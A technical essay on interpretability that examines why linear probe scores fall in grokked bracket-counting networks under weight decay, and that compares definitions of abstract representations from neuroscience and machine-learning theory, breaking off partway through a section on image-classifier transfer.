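In the main experiment for the puzzle, Xu took a network that had already grokked with ω = 1 and trained it further with one of four values of ω. The last column of the table below gives the probe's typical error as a fraction of the standard deviation of depth, which is $\sqrt{1-R^2}$.

| ω after grokking | Test accuracy | Linear probe R² | Typical probe error |
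|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.973 | 0.987 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.972 | 0.898 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.982 | 0.851 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.985 | 0.709 | 0.54 |

R² falls at every step, and the probe's typical error is almost five times as large at the bottom of the table as at the top. Accuracy rises by only 1.2 percentage points in total, and not at all between ω = 0 and ω = 0.5. So the network's accuracy hardly depends on ω here, even though the probe score changes a lot.

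No network grokked without weight decay during the first phase of training. Once a network has grokked, removing weight decay lowers accuracy by only 0.9 points (0.982 with it, 0.973 without it). The probe scores in the table come from networks that had already grokked. They don't show that the fall in R² helps the network to generalise, because the network with ω = 0 generalises almost as well and has an R² of 0.987.

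### Xu's evidence for re-encoding

Xu also fitted a multilayer probe for depth, which reached an R² of 0.990 on the grokked networks, with a spread of 0.003 over the three seeds. The linear probe reached about 0.86. This gap is the main evidence that the networks still encode depth, but nonlinearly. A quadratic probe, which also uses products of pairs of activations, reached only 0.59.

A network that had memorised its training strings had a higher linear score for depth than a grokked one, 0.95 against 0.71. Xu takes this as a sign that the memorising network stores depth explicitly, not that it computes depth better. That seems right, since the network fails at most of what it was built to do. For the current token (whether the bracket at this position opens or closes), the R² was 0.99 for the memorising network and 0.30 for the grokked one. Xu therefore describes the grokked network as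 more abstract, meaning that it drops surface features of the input. Later sections instead use "abstract" for a concept whose direction stays the same across contexts.

The attention patterns also changed. Before grokking, heads attended to specific positions, as in a lookup table. Afterwards they attended about equally to all earlier brackets, which is a good way to count. Xu links these changes to a theory in which the dominant direction of the weight updates follows the gradient before grokking and becomes a direction of compression afterwards.

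The claim that no information is lost hardly needs a multilayer probe. The network computes its answer from its last layer, so if it gets 98% of depths right, that layer must still contain the depth. The multilayer probe adds less evidence than it may seem to, since only something like a control task would show how much of the probe's accuracy comes from its own computation. The other half of Xu's interpretation, that the encoding became nonlinear and therefore less accessible, is the part that needs testing.

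The analysis in the next four subsections is not Xu's. It asks what else could produce the same scores.

### Counting by averaging produces a product

An attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors from the positions it attends to, and the weights add up to one. It can't add up the brackets directly. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* describes the standard way round this, so the natural place to start is that 2023 paper. Let each opening bracket contribute +1 and each closing bracket −1. If the head attends equally to all $t$ brackets so far, its output is

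$$a_t = \frac{\text{number open} - \text{number closed}}{t} = \frac{\text{depth}_t}{t}.$$

The head therefore yields the average sign, and depth is a product, $\text{depth}_t = a_t \cdot t$. Two prefixes in which three quarters of the brackets are opening ones show the difference:

| Brackets so far | Opening | Closing | Average sign | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6 | 2 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 16 | 12 | 4 | 0.5 | 8 |

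The head's output is the same in both cases, but the second depth is twice the first.

For some bracket tasks, the division by $t$ doesn't matter. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) gives a hand-built two-layer transformer that decides whether a string is balanced, also using uniform attention. *An Algebra of Transformers* (2026), which verifies this construction, calls the first head's output the normalised prefix balance. A string is balanced if the count never goes below zero and ends at zero, and dividing the count by $t$ doesn't change whether it is negative or zero. Xu's network must output the depth itself, which is harder, so it has to combine the average with the position somewhere.

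This gives a reason why a network that counts might have a lower linear score than one that memorises. If a layer stores the average sign along one direction and the position along another, a linear probe can't multiply them, just as it couldn't multiply "mine" by the player's turn in the Othello network. Xu also found uniform attention after grokking but not before.

But this product hurts a linear probe much less than the Othello one. In Othello both factors switched between +1 and −1, whereas here neither factor is ever negative, because a balanced string never closes more brackets than it has opened. The product of two non-negative numbers tends to grow when either factor does. Suppose we take the two prefixes above and add two with an average sign of 0.25: 8 brackets with depth 2, and 16 brackets with depth 4. The best linear prediction from the average and the position is off by exactly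 0.5 for each of the four depths. The squared errors add up to 1 and the squared deviations from the mean to 19, so R² is $1 - 1/19 \approx 0.95$. Real strings cover a wider range of averages and positions, so the exact figure will differ, but R² could easily stay high.

Another problem is that the product explains a low score right after the first attention step, but not at the last layer. Later parts of the network can undo the division, and the network's high accuracy shows that they do, so a linear probe on the last layer should benefit. The leftover average may still be there, but a linear probe can ignore it.

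### What a ridge penalty does to small activations

Xu doesn't explain how the linear probe was fitted. This matters because weight decay often makes activations smaller, and smaller activations alone lower R² if the probe has a fixed ridge penalty, as in the example at the end of the first section.

For one activation that is exactly proportional to depth (after subtracting the means) and has standard deviation $s$, the penalised probe predicts depth multiplied by a factor $k$, where

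$$k = \frac{s^2}{s^2+\lambda}, \qquad R^2 = 1-(1-k)^2.$$

For $\lambda = 0.01$ this gives:

| Standard deviation of the activation | $k$ | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.9999 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.36 |

There is no noise in this example and nothing nonlinear. Multiplying the activation by 20 would bring the last score back to the first.

The strength of a penalty depends on the software and the number of examples. In the Python library scikit-learn, *Ridge* minimises the sum of the squared errors plus alpha times the squared weights, with alpha equal to 1 by default. Because the errors are summed and not averaged, this default corresponds to $\lambda = 1/n$ for $n$ examples, so the value of 0.01 in the table is the default for 100 examples. If Xu fitted the probe with this default on all 1,200 positions of the training strings, an activation would need a standard deviation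 of about 0.027 to produce an R² of 0.709. With all 120,000 positions of the test strings, it would need a tenth of that. If Xu used ordinary least squares, which has no penalty, this explanation fails.

The formula also shows how much shrinkage it would take to reproduce Xu's results. Solving it for $s$ gives

$$s = \sqrt{\lambda\,\frac{k}{1-k}}, \qquad k = 1-\sqrt{1-R^2},$$

so the ratio between two values of $s$ depends only on the two R² values and not on λ. If the activation's scale is 1 for the network with ω = 0, the scales that reproduce the other three scores are 0.52, 0.45 and 0.33. In other words, a threefold fall in the size of the activations between ω = 0 and ω = 2 would be enough to produce the entire column of linear scores, given a suitable fixed penalty. That isn't a large fall for a fourfold range of strong weight decay plus a case with none.

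Scale alone could produce the whole pattern, although nothing shows that it did. Removing weight decay lets the weights grow again, because larger outputs keep lowering the cross-entropy even after the answers are right, and R² recovers. The memorising network had no weight decay, and its linear probe scores for both depth and token identity are high. Xu's plots of the average representation at each depth also show larger distances between depths in that network. A multilayer probe can do well on small activations if its own weights are free to grow.

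One could test this by rescaling every activation to unit variance, fitting the probe without a penalty on plenty of examples, and seeing whether the scores for ω = 0 and ω = 2 still differ. The code for the bracket networks is public, so the experiment would be easy to run.

### Why the quadratic probe's score is suspicious

The quadratic probe's R² of 0.59 doesn't fit well with any account of how the network stores depth. A quadratic probe that includes the linear terms can copy any linear probe by setting the weights on the quadratic terms to zero, so its best possible R² is at least as high as the linear probe's, which Xu puts at about 0.86. The reported score is 0.27 lower, which suggests a problem with the estimation or a probe with different inputs.

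The quadratic probe may do worse than the linear probe because it overfits. With 128 activations there are 8,256 squares and products, or 8,384 inputs with the linear terms, but the 50 training strings have only 1,200 positions. A model with seven times as many inputs as examples can fit the examples perfectly and still do badly on held-out data. A ridge penalty would also shrink the contribution of the products more than that of the linear terms, because the product of two activations with standard deviation 0.03 has a standard deviation of about 0.001. Or the probe may have left out the linear terms, or used only a few combinations of the activations to limit the number of products. In those cases the linear probe isn't a special case of the quadratic probe, so the quadratic probe may do worse.

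The quadratic probe scored 0.59, lower than the linear probe it seems to contain. Until someone explains why, the score is not safe evidence against the averaging account, under which a quadratic probe should read depth perfectly by multiplying the average sign by the position. Nor is it safe evidence that the encoding is too nonlinear for products to capture.

### The network has its own linear reader

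Depth is the label that the network was trained to predict. Xu's probing results are for "layer 1", which should be the second and last layer, since Xu numbers the layers from 0 in the companion paper. The next step is the output layer, which is linear and picks one of the 13 depths. (Some transformers rescale the activations just before this step.) If the probe takes the same vector as input, then the output layer is already a linear classifier that finds depth from that vector with an accuracy of about 98%, so depth can't have become inaccessible to linear classifiers in general.

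The apparent contradiction comes from using R² for a concept that the network treats as a set of classes. A perfect R² requires depth to increase evenly along a single direction, whereas the output layer only needs each depth's representation to match that depth's weights better than any other's. Suppose that the representations of the 13 depths are equally spaced, in order, along three quarters of a circle, and that all depths are equally common. A linear classifier that uses each depth's position on the circle as its weights has 100% accuracy, but the best linear regression has an R² of 0.87. If the depths are spread evenly round the full circle, accuracy is still 100%, but R² drops to 0.62.

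Xu's plots show something like this. In the memorising network, the average representations of the depths lie mostly along one axis, which accounts for 81% of their variance. In the grokked network, they form a smooth arc, and the largest axis accounts for only 34%. The arc encodes depth nonlinearly, so Xu's description is accurate in that sense, but the depth isn't necessarily harder for the network to extract.

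The arc can't be the full explanation if the regression has no penalty. My circle has two dimensions, but Xu's arc has more, and the regression can use each extra dimension to correct for the curve. If the 13 averages spread out in 12 independent dimensions, a linear function can assign them any 13 numbers, including the correct depths. An R² of 0.71 would then need another explanation, such as a penalty that limits the regression's use of the smaller dimensions, or a lot of variation between positions at the same depth.

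*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* gives some evidence of such variation in another bracket network, a two-layer transformer trained on strings with 20 types of bracket. In the vectors that its second attention layer compares, the direction encodes the depth and the length encodes the position, with longer vectors later in the string. The length doesn't affect which depth a linear classifier without a constant term predicts, since doubling it doubles all 13 scores and leaves the same one highest. But it does change a regression's prediction, so the output layer could recover the depth perfectly while the regression makes errors that depend on the position. These vectors come from the middle of the network, so they only suggest what Xu's last layer might look like.

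The accuracy of a 13-class linear probe on the same activations has yet to be measured. Chou and colleagues use this kind of probe to study grokking in other tasks, such as modular addition with 113 classes. They fit a regularised linear probe on the final representation, using the same labels and training/test split as the network, and compare its accuracy with the network's own. A gap means that the output layer is using the representation poorly. They find that before grokking, the output layer is biased towards the training data while the representation is already gradually improving. For the bracket network, such a probe would presumably be at least about as accurate as the output layer. If its accuracy stayed near 98% while R² fell to 0.71, the question would be why regression does worse, not why the concept became less accessible.

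### When to take the measurement

Several of the scores for the grokked network seem inconsistent. The linear R² averages 0.86 over three seeds, with a spread of 0.01, but the comparison with the memorising network uses 0.71, and another late score is 0.67. The table of interventions lists 0.851 for ω = 1 and 0.709 for ω = 2. The networks in the comparison were supposed to have ω = 1, so 0.71 looks far too low, given how little the seeds differ. The scores may come from different training steps, layers or differently fitted probes.

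Training steps are a plausible cause, because networks keep changing long after their test accuracy has settled. In the bracket networks, Xu tracked the singular values of an attention matrix, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches each of its main directions. The two largest started nearly equal, at 1.39 and 1.36. By step 20,000 in one run, the largest was 1.24 and the second was below 0.001, so the matrix had practically collapsed to a single direction. Most of the collapse came after grokking; the run had reached 95% test accuracy at step 600.

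Other groups found the same delay in networks trained on modular arithmetic. They use the effective rank, which summarises how many directions a matrix uses. For example, a matrix with $k$ equal nonzero singular values and the rest zero has an effective rank of $k$. Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, trained one-layer transformers that memorised their data within 250 steps and grokked between steps 6,500 and 21,000. The effective rank of one weight matrix fell fastest about 900 steps after grokking, however late the network grokked. It fell by about 60% in the networks that grokked and by 15–23% in those that only memorised.

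The delay can be much longer. Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, trained simpler networks without attention and found that the effective rank of the embedding (the table of vectors that represent the input tokens) kept falling for at least 10,000 steps after grokking. In the fastest runs, it fell from about 50 at grokking to about 7. In transformers trained to the end, the effective rank at grokking was 1.3 to 1.5 times its final value. In a small comparison, adding layer normalisation, which rescales each activation vector to a standard size, reduced the share of the compression completed by grokking from 87% to 25%.

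Even a probe fitted late in training may not reflect the network's final state. After grokking, the effective rank of some of Truong's networks with ω = 0.5 stayed at about 22 for a while, then fell to about 4 as the overall size of their weights roughly doubled. A probe fitted during that plateau would be measuring a rather different network from one fitted after the fall.

*Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (2025) measures how far representations of the same class scatter around their average. At every strength of weight decay, this scatter fell as test accuracy rose rather than later, and stronger weight decay made both happen earlier. Less scatter within a class should help a linear probe, but a loss of directions may hurt a regression. The first change can therefore raise R² and the second lower it, at different times. Networks trained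 with different values of ω may also differ at a fixed step partly because they are at different stages of the same process.

These measurements are of the rank of weight matrices, not probe scores. They also don't show that weight decay always causes compression. In Mehendale and Chopra's other architecture, a network with one hidden layer trained on squared error, effective rank fell late in training by about 15% without weight decay but only 0.5% with ω = 0.1, because weight decay limited the growth of the leading directions. Compression doesn't seem to cause grokking either. When Mehendale and Chopra forced the transformer's matrices to have a low rank from the start, grokking happened no sooner, and with a low-rank embedding it never happened in 15 of 20 runs. This agrees with the bracket experiment, where the network with an R² of 0.987 was nearly as accurate as the others.

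### Lowering weight decay to make a network easier to read

Based on this intervention, Xu proposes training with strong weight decay until the network groks, then reducing it to make the representations linearly readable while keeping the algorithm in place. In the bracket network, reducing weight decay raised R² from 0.85 to 0.99 and left accuracy at 0.97. This would give interpretability researchers a simple way to get a network whose computation is easier to follow.

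Further training makes sense only if the depth has become hard to read with a well-fitted linear probe, whether a regression or a classifier. If R² fell because the ridge penalty was fixed, rescaling the activations would achieve the same thing without changing the network. If it fell because the arc bends, using a classifier instead of the regression might be enough. Further training also replaces the network one wanted to understand with a slightly different one, which makes 0.9 percentage points more errors. Similar accuracy is decent evidence that the new network still counts, but it doesn't prove that the intermediate steps are the same. The network also may not use a concept that becomes readable in this way, and showing that it does requires removal tests like those other researchers have run on bracket networks.

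The evidence for the proposal comes from very small models. Xu trained networks of 150,000 to 1.5 million weights on two tasks, counting brackets and translating simple commands into actions, with between 50 and 2,048 training examples. Xu has seen some related patterns in weight updates in models of up to 124 million weights, but hasn't tested the role of weight decay at that size. The bracket task is also unusually convenient because everyone knows in advance that depth is the right quantity to look for. Researchers often don't agree on the right quantity in a language model, so a low score could just as well mean that the researcher has chosen the wrong label, as with the black and white discs in Othello.

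## The shape-and-colour network: what it means for a representation to be abstract

Xu called the grokked bracket network more abstract, meaning that surface details had become harder to read linearly. Neuroscientists, and recently some machine-learning theorists, instead call a concept abstract when it has the same direction in every context, so that the vector from "queen" to "king" is parallel to the one from "woman" to "man". A probe fitted in one context then works in the others too. This kind of abstraction makes linear reading more reliable, so the definition gives no reason to expect probe scores to fall.

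Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, worked out how this property develops during training. Their network receives four equally common classes of input: red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles.

### The abstraction score

Let $\mu$ stand for the average representation of a class. The direction for shape can be measured once among the red objects and once among the blue ones:

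$$u_{\text{red}} = \mu_{\text{red square}} - \mu_{\text{red circle}}, \qquad u_{\text{blue}} = \mu_{\text{blue square}} - \mu_{\text{blue circle}}.$$

The abstraction score α is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite.

To see what lowers α, let $s$ be +1 for squares and −1 for circles, and let $c$ be +1 for red and −1 for blue. Any four class averages can be written as

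$$\mu_{s,c} = r_0 + s\,r_S + c\,r_C + sc\,r_{SC}.$$

Here $r_S$ depends only on shape and $r_C$ only on colour. The last component, $r_{SC}$, is an interaction, which changes sign when either the shape or the colour changes. Going from circle to square therefore moves the average by $2(r_S + r_{SC})$ among red objects and by $2(r_S - r_{SC})$ among blue ones. Yang and colleagues assume that the components are perpendicular. The two directions then have the same length, and their cosine is

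$$\alpha = \frac{\lVert r_S\rVert^2 - \lVert r_{SC}\rVert^2}{\lVert r_S\rVert^2 + \lVert r_{SC}\rVert^2} = \frac{1-\nu}{1+\nu}, \qquad \nu = \frac{\lVert r_{SC}\rVert^2}{\lVert r_S\rVert^2}.$$

So ν is the strength of the interaction relative to that of shape. Because the colour component $r_C$ doesn't appear in the formula, a representation can be perfectly abstract for shape no matter how strongly it encodes colour. Abstraction in this sense doesn't require dropping other details.

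If $a$ is the shape and $b$ the colour in the product example from the first section, the representation $(a, b)$ has no interaction, so α = 1. In $(a, b, ab)$ the interaction is as strong as the shape component, so α = 0. A probe trained on all four classes classifies the shape perfectly from the first coordinate in both cases.

α can be −1, as in the Othello network. The network stores discs as "mine" and "yours", so if we treat whose turn it is as the context, the direction that represents "black" on black's turns represents "white" on white's turns.

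### How well a probe transfers

Suppose that someone fits a shape probe on red objects and then uses it on blue ones. The simplest such probe measures how far a representation lies along $u_{\text{red}}$. Blue squares and blue circles lie, on average, half the length of $u_{\text{blue}}$ to either side of their midpoint. Measured along the red direction, this distance shrinks by the cosine of the angle between the two directions, which is α. Individual objects also scatter around their class average. If the scatter along the probe's direction is normal with standard deviation σ, the probe gets an object wrong whenever the scatter carries it across the midpoint, which happens with probability

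$$\text{transfer error} \approx \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\lVert u_{\text{blue}}\rVert}{2\sigma}\,\alpha\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. For a probe trained on blue objects as well as tested on them, the two directions coincide, so α drops out of the formula.

In the table below, $\lVert u_{\text{blue}}\rVert/2\sigma = 2$. The last column, for an ordinary probe trained and tested on all four classes, is an addition to the theory of Yang and colleagues. It assumes equal scatter in every direction, so the best probe uses only $r_S$ and has error $\Phi(-2\sqrt{(1+\alpha)/2})$.

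| α | Red to blue | Blue to blue | Both colours to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 2.3% | 4.2% |
| 0 | 50% | 2.3% | 7.9% |

As α falls from 1 to 0, the ordinary probe's accuracy drops by less than 6 points, while the transferred probe's accuracy falls to chance. At α = −1, the transferred probe would be wrong 97.7% of the time. Yang and colleagues trained a deep ReLU network on synthetic data, and its measured transfer error stayed close to the formula's prediction throughout training.

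Multiplying all the activations by the same number changes neither α nor the transfer error, because it scales the directions and the scatter equally. The scale of the activations was one possible explanation for Xu's falling R², so measuring α as well would have helped.

### Where the idea comes from

The measure comes from *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (Bernardi, Benna and colleagues, 2020). Two monkeys learned whether to release or keep holding a button after each of four images. Every 50 to 70 trials, without any signal, the correct action reversed for all four images. Once the monkeys had seen one or more images under the new rule, they did better than chance on those they hadn't yet seen since the switch. They seemed to know that there were two contexts.

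Bernardi and colleagues recorded 1,378 neurons in the hippocampus and two parts of the prefrontal cortex to find out whether these areas represented context abstractly. In their main test, cross-condition generalisation, they fitted a linear decoder on some combinations of context, action and reward and tested it on others. An ordinary held-out test uses new trials of the same combinations as in training. They also defined a parallelism score, which extends the abstraction score to more than four classes by averaging the cosines over pairs of directions.

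The two tests can give very different results. In one part of the prefrontal cortex, just after an image appeared, an ordinary decoder read the context with about 90% accuracy, but cross-condition generalisation was at chance. In another part, just before the image appeared, ordinary accuracy was also about 90% but cross-condition accuracy was about 80%, so ordinary accuracy alone could not distinguish the two cases.

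The evidence that the difference matters for behaviour is weaker. Cross-condition accuracy for context was 7 to 11 points lower before trials on which the monkeys made mistakes than before correct ones. Ordinary accuracy dropped by 5 to 7 points, which was nearly as much in the two prefrontal areas. This drop was not statistically significant, but its margin of error was about three times as wide. The results therefore don't establish that abstraction predicts mistakes better than ordinary decodability does.

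Parallel directions don't guarantee good transfer either. If changing the colour also moves every representation along the shape direction, the four classes form a slanted parallelogram, and a probe that keeps the threshold it learned on red objects can misclassify blue ones even at α = 1. The transfer formula avoids this by re-centring the probe on the midpoint of the blue classes. Bernardi and colleagues also warn that transfer can fail because the blue classes are too close together, or because uneven noise tilts the fitted probe away from the line between the class averages.

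### What determines abstraction after training

Yang and colleagues start with a linear network that has one hidden layer. Inputs and labels each have a ν of their own, $\nu_x$ and $\nu_y$. Labels that state shape and colour as two separate numbers have no interaction, so $\nu_y = 0$. The value can be larger when the target is noisy, as in next-token prediction. After unlimited training, the abstraction score of the hidden layer is

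$$\alpha_\infty = \frac{1-\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}{1+\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}.$$

It is therefore enough for either the inputs or the labels to be free of interaction. In one of their simulations, with $\nu_x = 0.39$ and $\nu_y = 0.08$, the abstraction score is 0.44 for the inputs, 0.85 for the labels, and 0.70 for the hidden layer after training.

The square root comes from the way each component grows. Let $\lambda$ be the strength of one component in the hidden layer (proportional to its squared length), and let $\lambda_x$ and $\lambda_y$ be its strengths in the inputs and the labels. Then

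$$\frac{d\lambda}{dt} = \frac{2\gamma\,\lambda_x\lambda_y\,\lambda}{(1+\gamma\lambda)^2},$$

where $1/\gamma$ is the strength of a ridge penalty on the output layer. While $\lambda$ is small, it grows exponentially at a rate proportional to $\lambda_x\lambda_y$. Once it is large, its growth slows in proportion to its size. Its square then rises at a steady rate, so $\lambda$ ends up proportional to $\sqrt{\lambda_x\lambda_y}$, and dividing the interaction's strength by that of shape gives $\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}$.

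When the initial weights are tiny and shape is the stronger component, the exponential phase puts shape so far ahead of the interaction that α comes close to 1. α then declines as the interaction catches up. The smaller the initial weights, the longer α stays near 1. Someone who stopped training during this period would conclude that the representation was perfectly abstract.

Depth gives the labels more influence. With $L$ hidden layers whose weights grow at the same rate, the last layer's ν ends at $\nu_x^{1/(L+1)}\,\nu_y^{L/(L+1)}$. For $\nu_x = 0.7$ and $\nu_y = 0.1$, the final abstraction score is 0.58 with one hidden layer and 0.78 with eight, and it can't exceed the labels' own score of 0.82. Yang and colleagues also trained small image networks on red and blue cubes and spheres, and found that deeper networks ended up more abstract, as did later layers within a network.

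They found a similar order in existing recordings from the macaque visual system. Probes for whether an object is natural and whether it has limbs transferred with 66% and 60% accuracy in a late visual area, but only 39% and 37% in an earlier one. Accuracy below 50% suggests that the earlier area's directions partly reverse between contexts.

Nonlinear functions work against abstraction. Yang and colleagues prove, for infinitely wide networks with one hidden layer, that ReLU and an S-shaped alternative multiply α by a factor between 0 and 1, so neither can increase a positive α. ReLU also weakens the labels' influence on training. In a linear network, labels with $\nu_y = 0$ guarantee α = 1, whatever the inputs. In the version of the ReLU network they solved, this holds only if $\nu_x$ is at most 1, and only before the ReLU is applied.

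### Tests on DINOv3 and Gemma 4

If the nonlinear function lowers abstraction, removing it should raise it. Yang and colleagues tested this on two large pretrained models. In the block just before the measured activations, they replaced the function with one that returns its input unchanged, and they left the rest of the network as it was. In DINOv3, an image model from Meta, α for cube against sphere rose or stayed the same in each of the 24 layers.

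In Gemma 4 E2B, a small language model from Google, the concepts were 18 pairs of languages, such as English and Spanish. Each concept had 80 word pairs, such as "water" and "agua", and α was the average cosine between the difference vectors of any two word pairs. Removing the function raised α for all 18 concepts, from 0.207 to 0.242 on average. Probes were also trained to tell the languages apart on 40 of the word pairs and tested on the other 40. Removing the function raised their average accuracy from 94.4% to 95.3%. Accuracy fell only for French–Spanish, from 85.0% to 83.8%.

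A gain of one point is modest, but accuracy on new words started at 94%, even though α was only 0.21. Accuracy can be this high because the probe learns from 40 contexts, whereas the transfer formula is for a probe fitted in one. The components that the 40 directions share add up, and the rest largely cancel. If the average cosine between unit vectors is 0.207, the mean of 40 of them has a cosine of about 0.43 with a new one. A low α is therefore a much smaller problem for a probe trained on many contexts.

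### Weight decay on every layer

It would be convenient if this theory said what weight decay does to abstraction, but its loss function is

$$\tfrac12\lVert W_r W X - Y\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{2\gamma}\lVert W_r\rVert^2.$$

The penalty applies only to the readout $W_r$, not to the weights $W$ that produce the representation. Yang and colleagues justify this by noting, correctly, that α doesn't depend on the scale of $W$, but a penalty on $W$ can also change the strength of one component relative to another. Their experiments don't show whether this happens, because the trained image networks had a weight decay of at most $10^{-5}$. At their learning rate, decay alone would take at least about 70 million steps to halve a weight, and the longest runs lasted only about 2,500.

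We can get a first idea by adding a penalty $\tfrac12\mu\lVert W\rVert^2$ to their model. (This calculation is not in their paper.) The growth equation becomes

$$\frac{d\lambda}{dt} = 2\lambda\left(\frac{\gamma\lambda_x\lambda_y}{(1+\gamma\lambda)^2} - \mu\right),$$

so each component settles at $\lambda = \big(\sqrt{\gamma\lambda_x\lambda_y/\mu} - 1\big)/\gamma$, or at zero if $\gamma\lambda_x\lambda_y \le \mu$. With γ = 1, and with $\lambda_x\lambda_y$ equal to 100 for shape and 4 for the interaction, the results are:

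| μ | Strength of shape | Strength of interaction | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | keeps growing | keeps growing | tends to 0.67 |
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | undefined |

Weight decay makes shape more abstract here by removing the weaker interaction first. A feature that the labels don't depend on has $\lambda_y = 0$, so it keeps its initial strength without weight decay and fades to zero with any amount of it. This resembles the loss of token identity in the bracket network, but it doesn't explain the lower R² for depth. The bracket network has to output depth, just as this network has to output shape, and shape stays linearly decodable until the penalty is strong enough to remove it entirely. The calculation also assumes a linear network trained with plain gradient descent, whereas Xu's transformer was nonlinear and trained with a different method.

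Wang, Johnston and Fusi (2025), in *A mathematical theory for understanding when abstract representations emerge in neural networks*, study nonlinear networks and do penalise the weights of both layers. They prove that if such a network is trained to output several binary concepts, its hidden layer has α = 1 for all of them at every global minimum of the loss. This holds for ReLU and for a range of inputs, from mutually perpendicular ones to those that already have the geometry of the labels. But the theorem only covers labels without any interaction. It also doesn't establish how quickly training reaches a global minimum, or how α varies with the strength of the penalty in a network that hasn't reached one. For a transformer like Xu's, the effect of ω on α is still an open question.

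### The same geometry in language models

Zeng and Wang turned the monkeys' task into text in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026). The model is given a made-up word such as "baf", answers "left" or "right", and is then told how much money it has won. From time to time, all the correct answers reverse without warning. A model that has inferred that there are two contexts can switch its answers for every word after a single mistake. Open models from the Llama and Qwen families did this in only 16.2% of sessions.

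In those sessions, the model represented the context more abstractly. Cross-condition accuracy for context was 85.0% in sessions with this behaviour and 75.4% in sessions without it. Parallelism was also higher (0.50 compared with 0.41), as was ordinary decoding accuracy (86.2% compared with 78.8%). Probes could identify the made-up word with about 99% accuracy in both kinds of session, so the greater abstraction came without any loss of surface detail.

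Zeng and Wang then tried to produce the behaviour. Fine-tuning the models on text from the task raised the share of successful sessions to 76.1%, and the context became more abstract too. They also trained models with a regulariser that penalises differences between a concept's directions in different contexts. This regulariser, which has no language-modelling term, raised the share to 43.2%. It helped most in the higher layers and had no clear effect in the lower ones.

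The second experiment is better evidence that abstraction is useful, because nothing in it rewards correct answers. But computing the penalty requires knowing the true context of each trial, which the model otherwise has to infer. Some of the improvement may come from that extra information rather than from the parallel directions.

### What a consistent direction costs

Making a representation abstract limits which other groupings a linear decoder can read from it. The monkeys' task in Bernardi and colleagues' study has eight combinations of context, action and reward, which can be divided into two groups of four in 35 ways, most of them arbitrary. Bernardi and colleagues call the average accuracy of a linear decoder over all 35 groupings the shattering dimensionality. If every combination has a random representation, a decoder can read all the groupings, but none of them transfers to new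 combinations. If there are only two concepts and the four classes sit at the corners of a square, both concepts transfer, but no linear decoder can read the product of the two concepts, which groups the corners by diagonal.

Adding a third coordinate to the square makes the product readable and the concepts less abstract. Take the representation $(a, b, k\,ab)$ with normal noise of standard deviation 0.5 in each coordinate:

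| $k$ | α | Shape error, ordinary probe | Shape error, red to blue | Product error, third coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 2.3% | 9.0% | 16% |
| 1 | 0 | 2.3% | 50% | 2.3% |

Both errors depend on the noise. If we halve it and keep $k$ at 0.5, the transfer error drops to 0.4% and the product error to 2.3%, so a slightly bent square can keep both low. Bernardi and colleagues call the trade-off typical but not necessary, and their recordings support this. After an image appeared, the average accuracy over the 35 groupings was 88% or 89% in each brain area, while action and reward still transferred to new combinations. They also trained a small network to report whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 8 was odd or even, and whether it was above 4. Linear decoders averaged 96% accuracy on the 35 groupings of digits, but only the two trained groupings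 transferred better than chance.

So a consistent direction for a concept makes combinations of concepts harder to decode linearly, but only to the extent that noise causes this trade-off. The concept itself remains equally decodable, with the same ordinary error in every row of the table. A consistent direction also doesn't require losing information about the other concepts, as Chung and Abbott (2021) point out in their review, *Neural population geometry*. Abstraction in Xu's sense trades off against linear decodability by definition, because it is identified by a lower score for surface detail.

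We therefore can't tell from Xu's probe scores whether the bracket network became more abstract in the neuroscientists' sense. One test would be to fit a depth probe on the first half of each string and test it on the second half, at each strength of weight decay. If stronger weight decay improved this transfer while lowering the ordinary R², the network would have gained a more consistent direction for depth even though depth had become harder to read by regression.

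## Image classifiers: regularisers that raise accuracy and lower linear scores on other concepts

In the bracket network, R² fell for the label that the network was trained to predict. In an older case, image classifiers, regularisation raises test accuracy and lowers linear probe scores, but those scores are for concepts that the network never had to output. A network that answers correctly must still hold the answer somewhere, but it can lose other information without making more mistakes, so a low score for another concept may mean that the information is gone.

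### Nine losses and eight other datasets

In *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* (2020), Kornblith, Chen and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand categories, with nine losses. The baseline was ordinary cross-entropy, and most of the others acted as regularisers near the output. Label smoothing trains the network towards slightly less than full confidence in the right class. Dropout sets random activations in the last hidden layer to zero during training. One method penalises the squared weights of the output layer, and another penalises the squared outputs. Cosine softmax uses only the angle between the representation and each class's weights.

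They trained eight networks per loss, froze them, and fitted logistic probes to the last hidden layer on eight other datasets, including food dishes, car models and pet breeds. The table shows percentage accuracy for seven of the losses.

| Loss | ImageNet | Class separation | Food | Cars | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 77.0 | 0.35 | 74.6 | 60.3 | 92.0 |
| Label smoothing | 77.6 | 0.42 | 72.7 | 54.8 | 92.9 |
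| Dropout | 77.5 | 0.46 | 72.6 | 54.7 | 92.6 |
| Stronger penalty on output weights | 77.7 | 0.57 | 70.6 | 50.3 | 92.4 |
| Penalty on outputs | 77.7 | 0.60 | 68.1 | 48.3 | 92.3 |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9 | 0.64 | 62.0 | 36.7 | 91.1 |
| Squared error | 77.2 | 0.85 | 39.8 | 15.3 | 84.7 |

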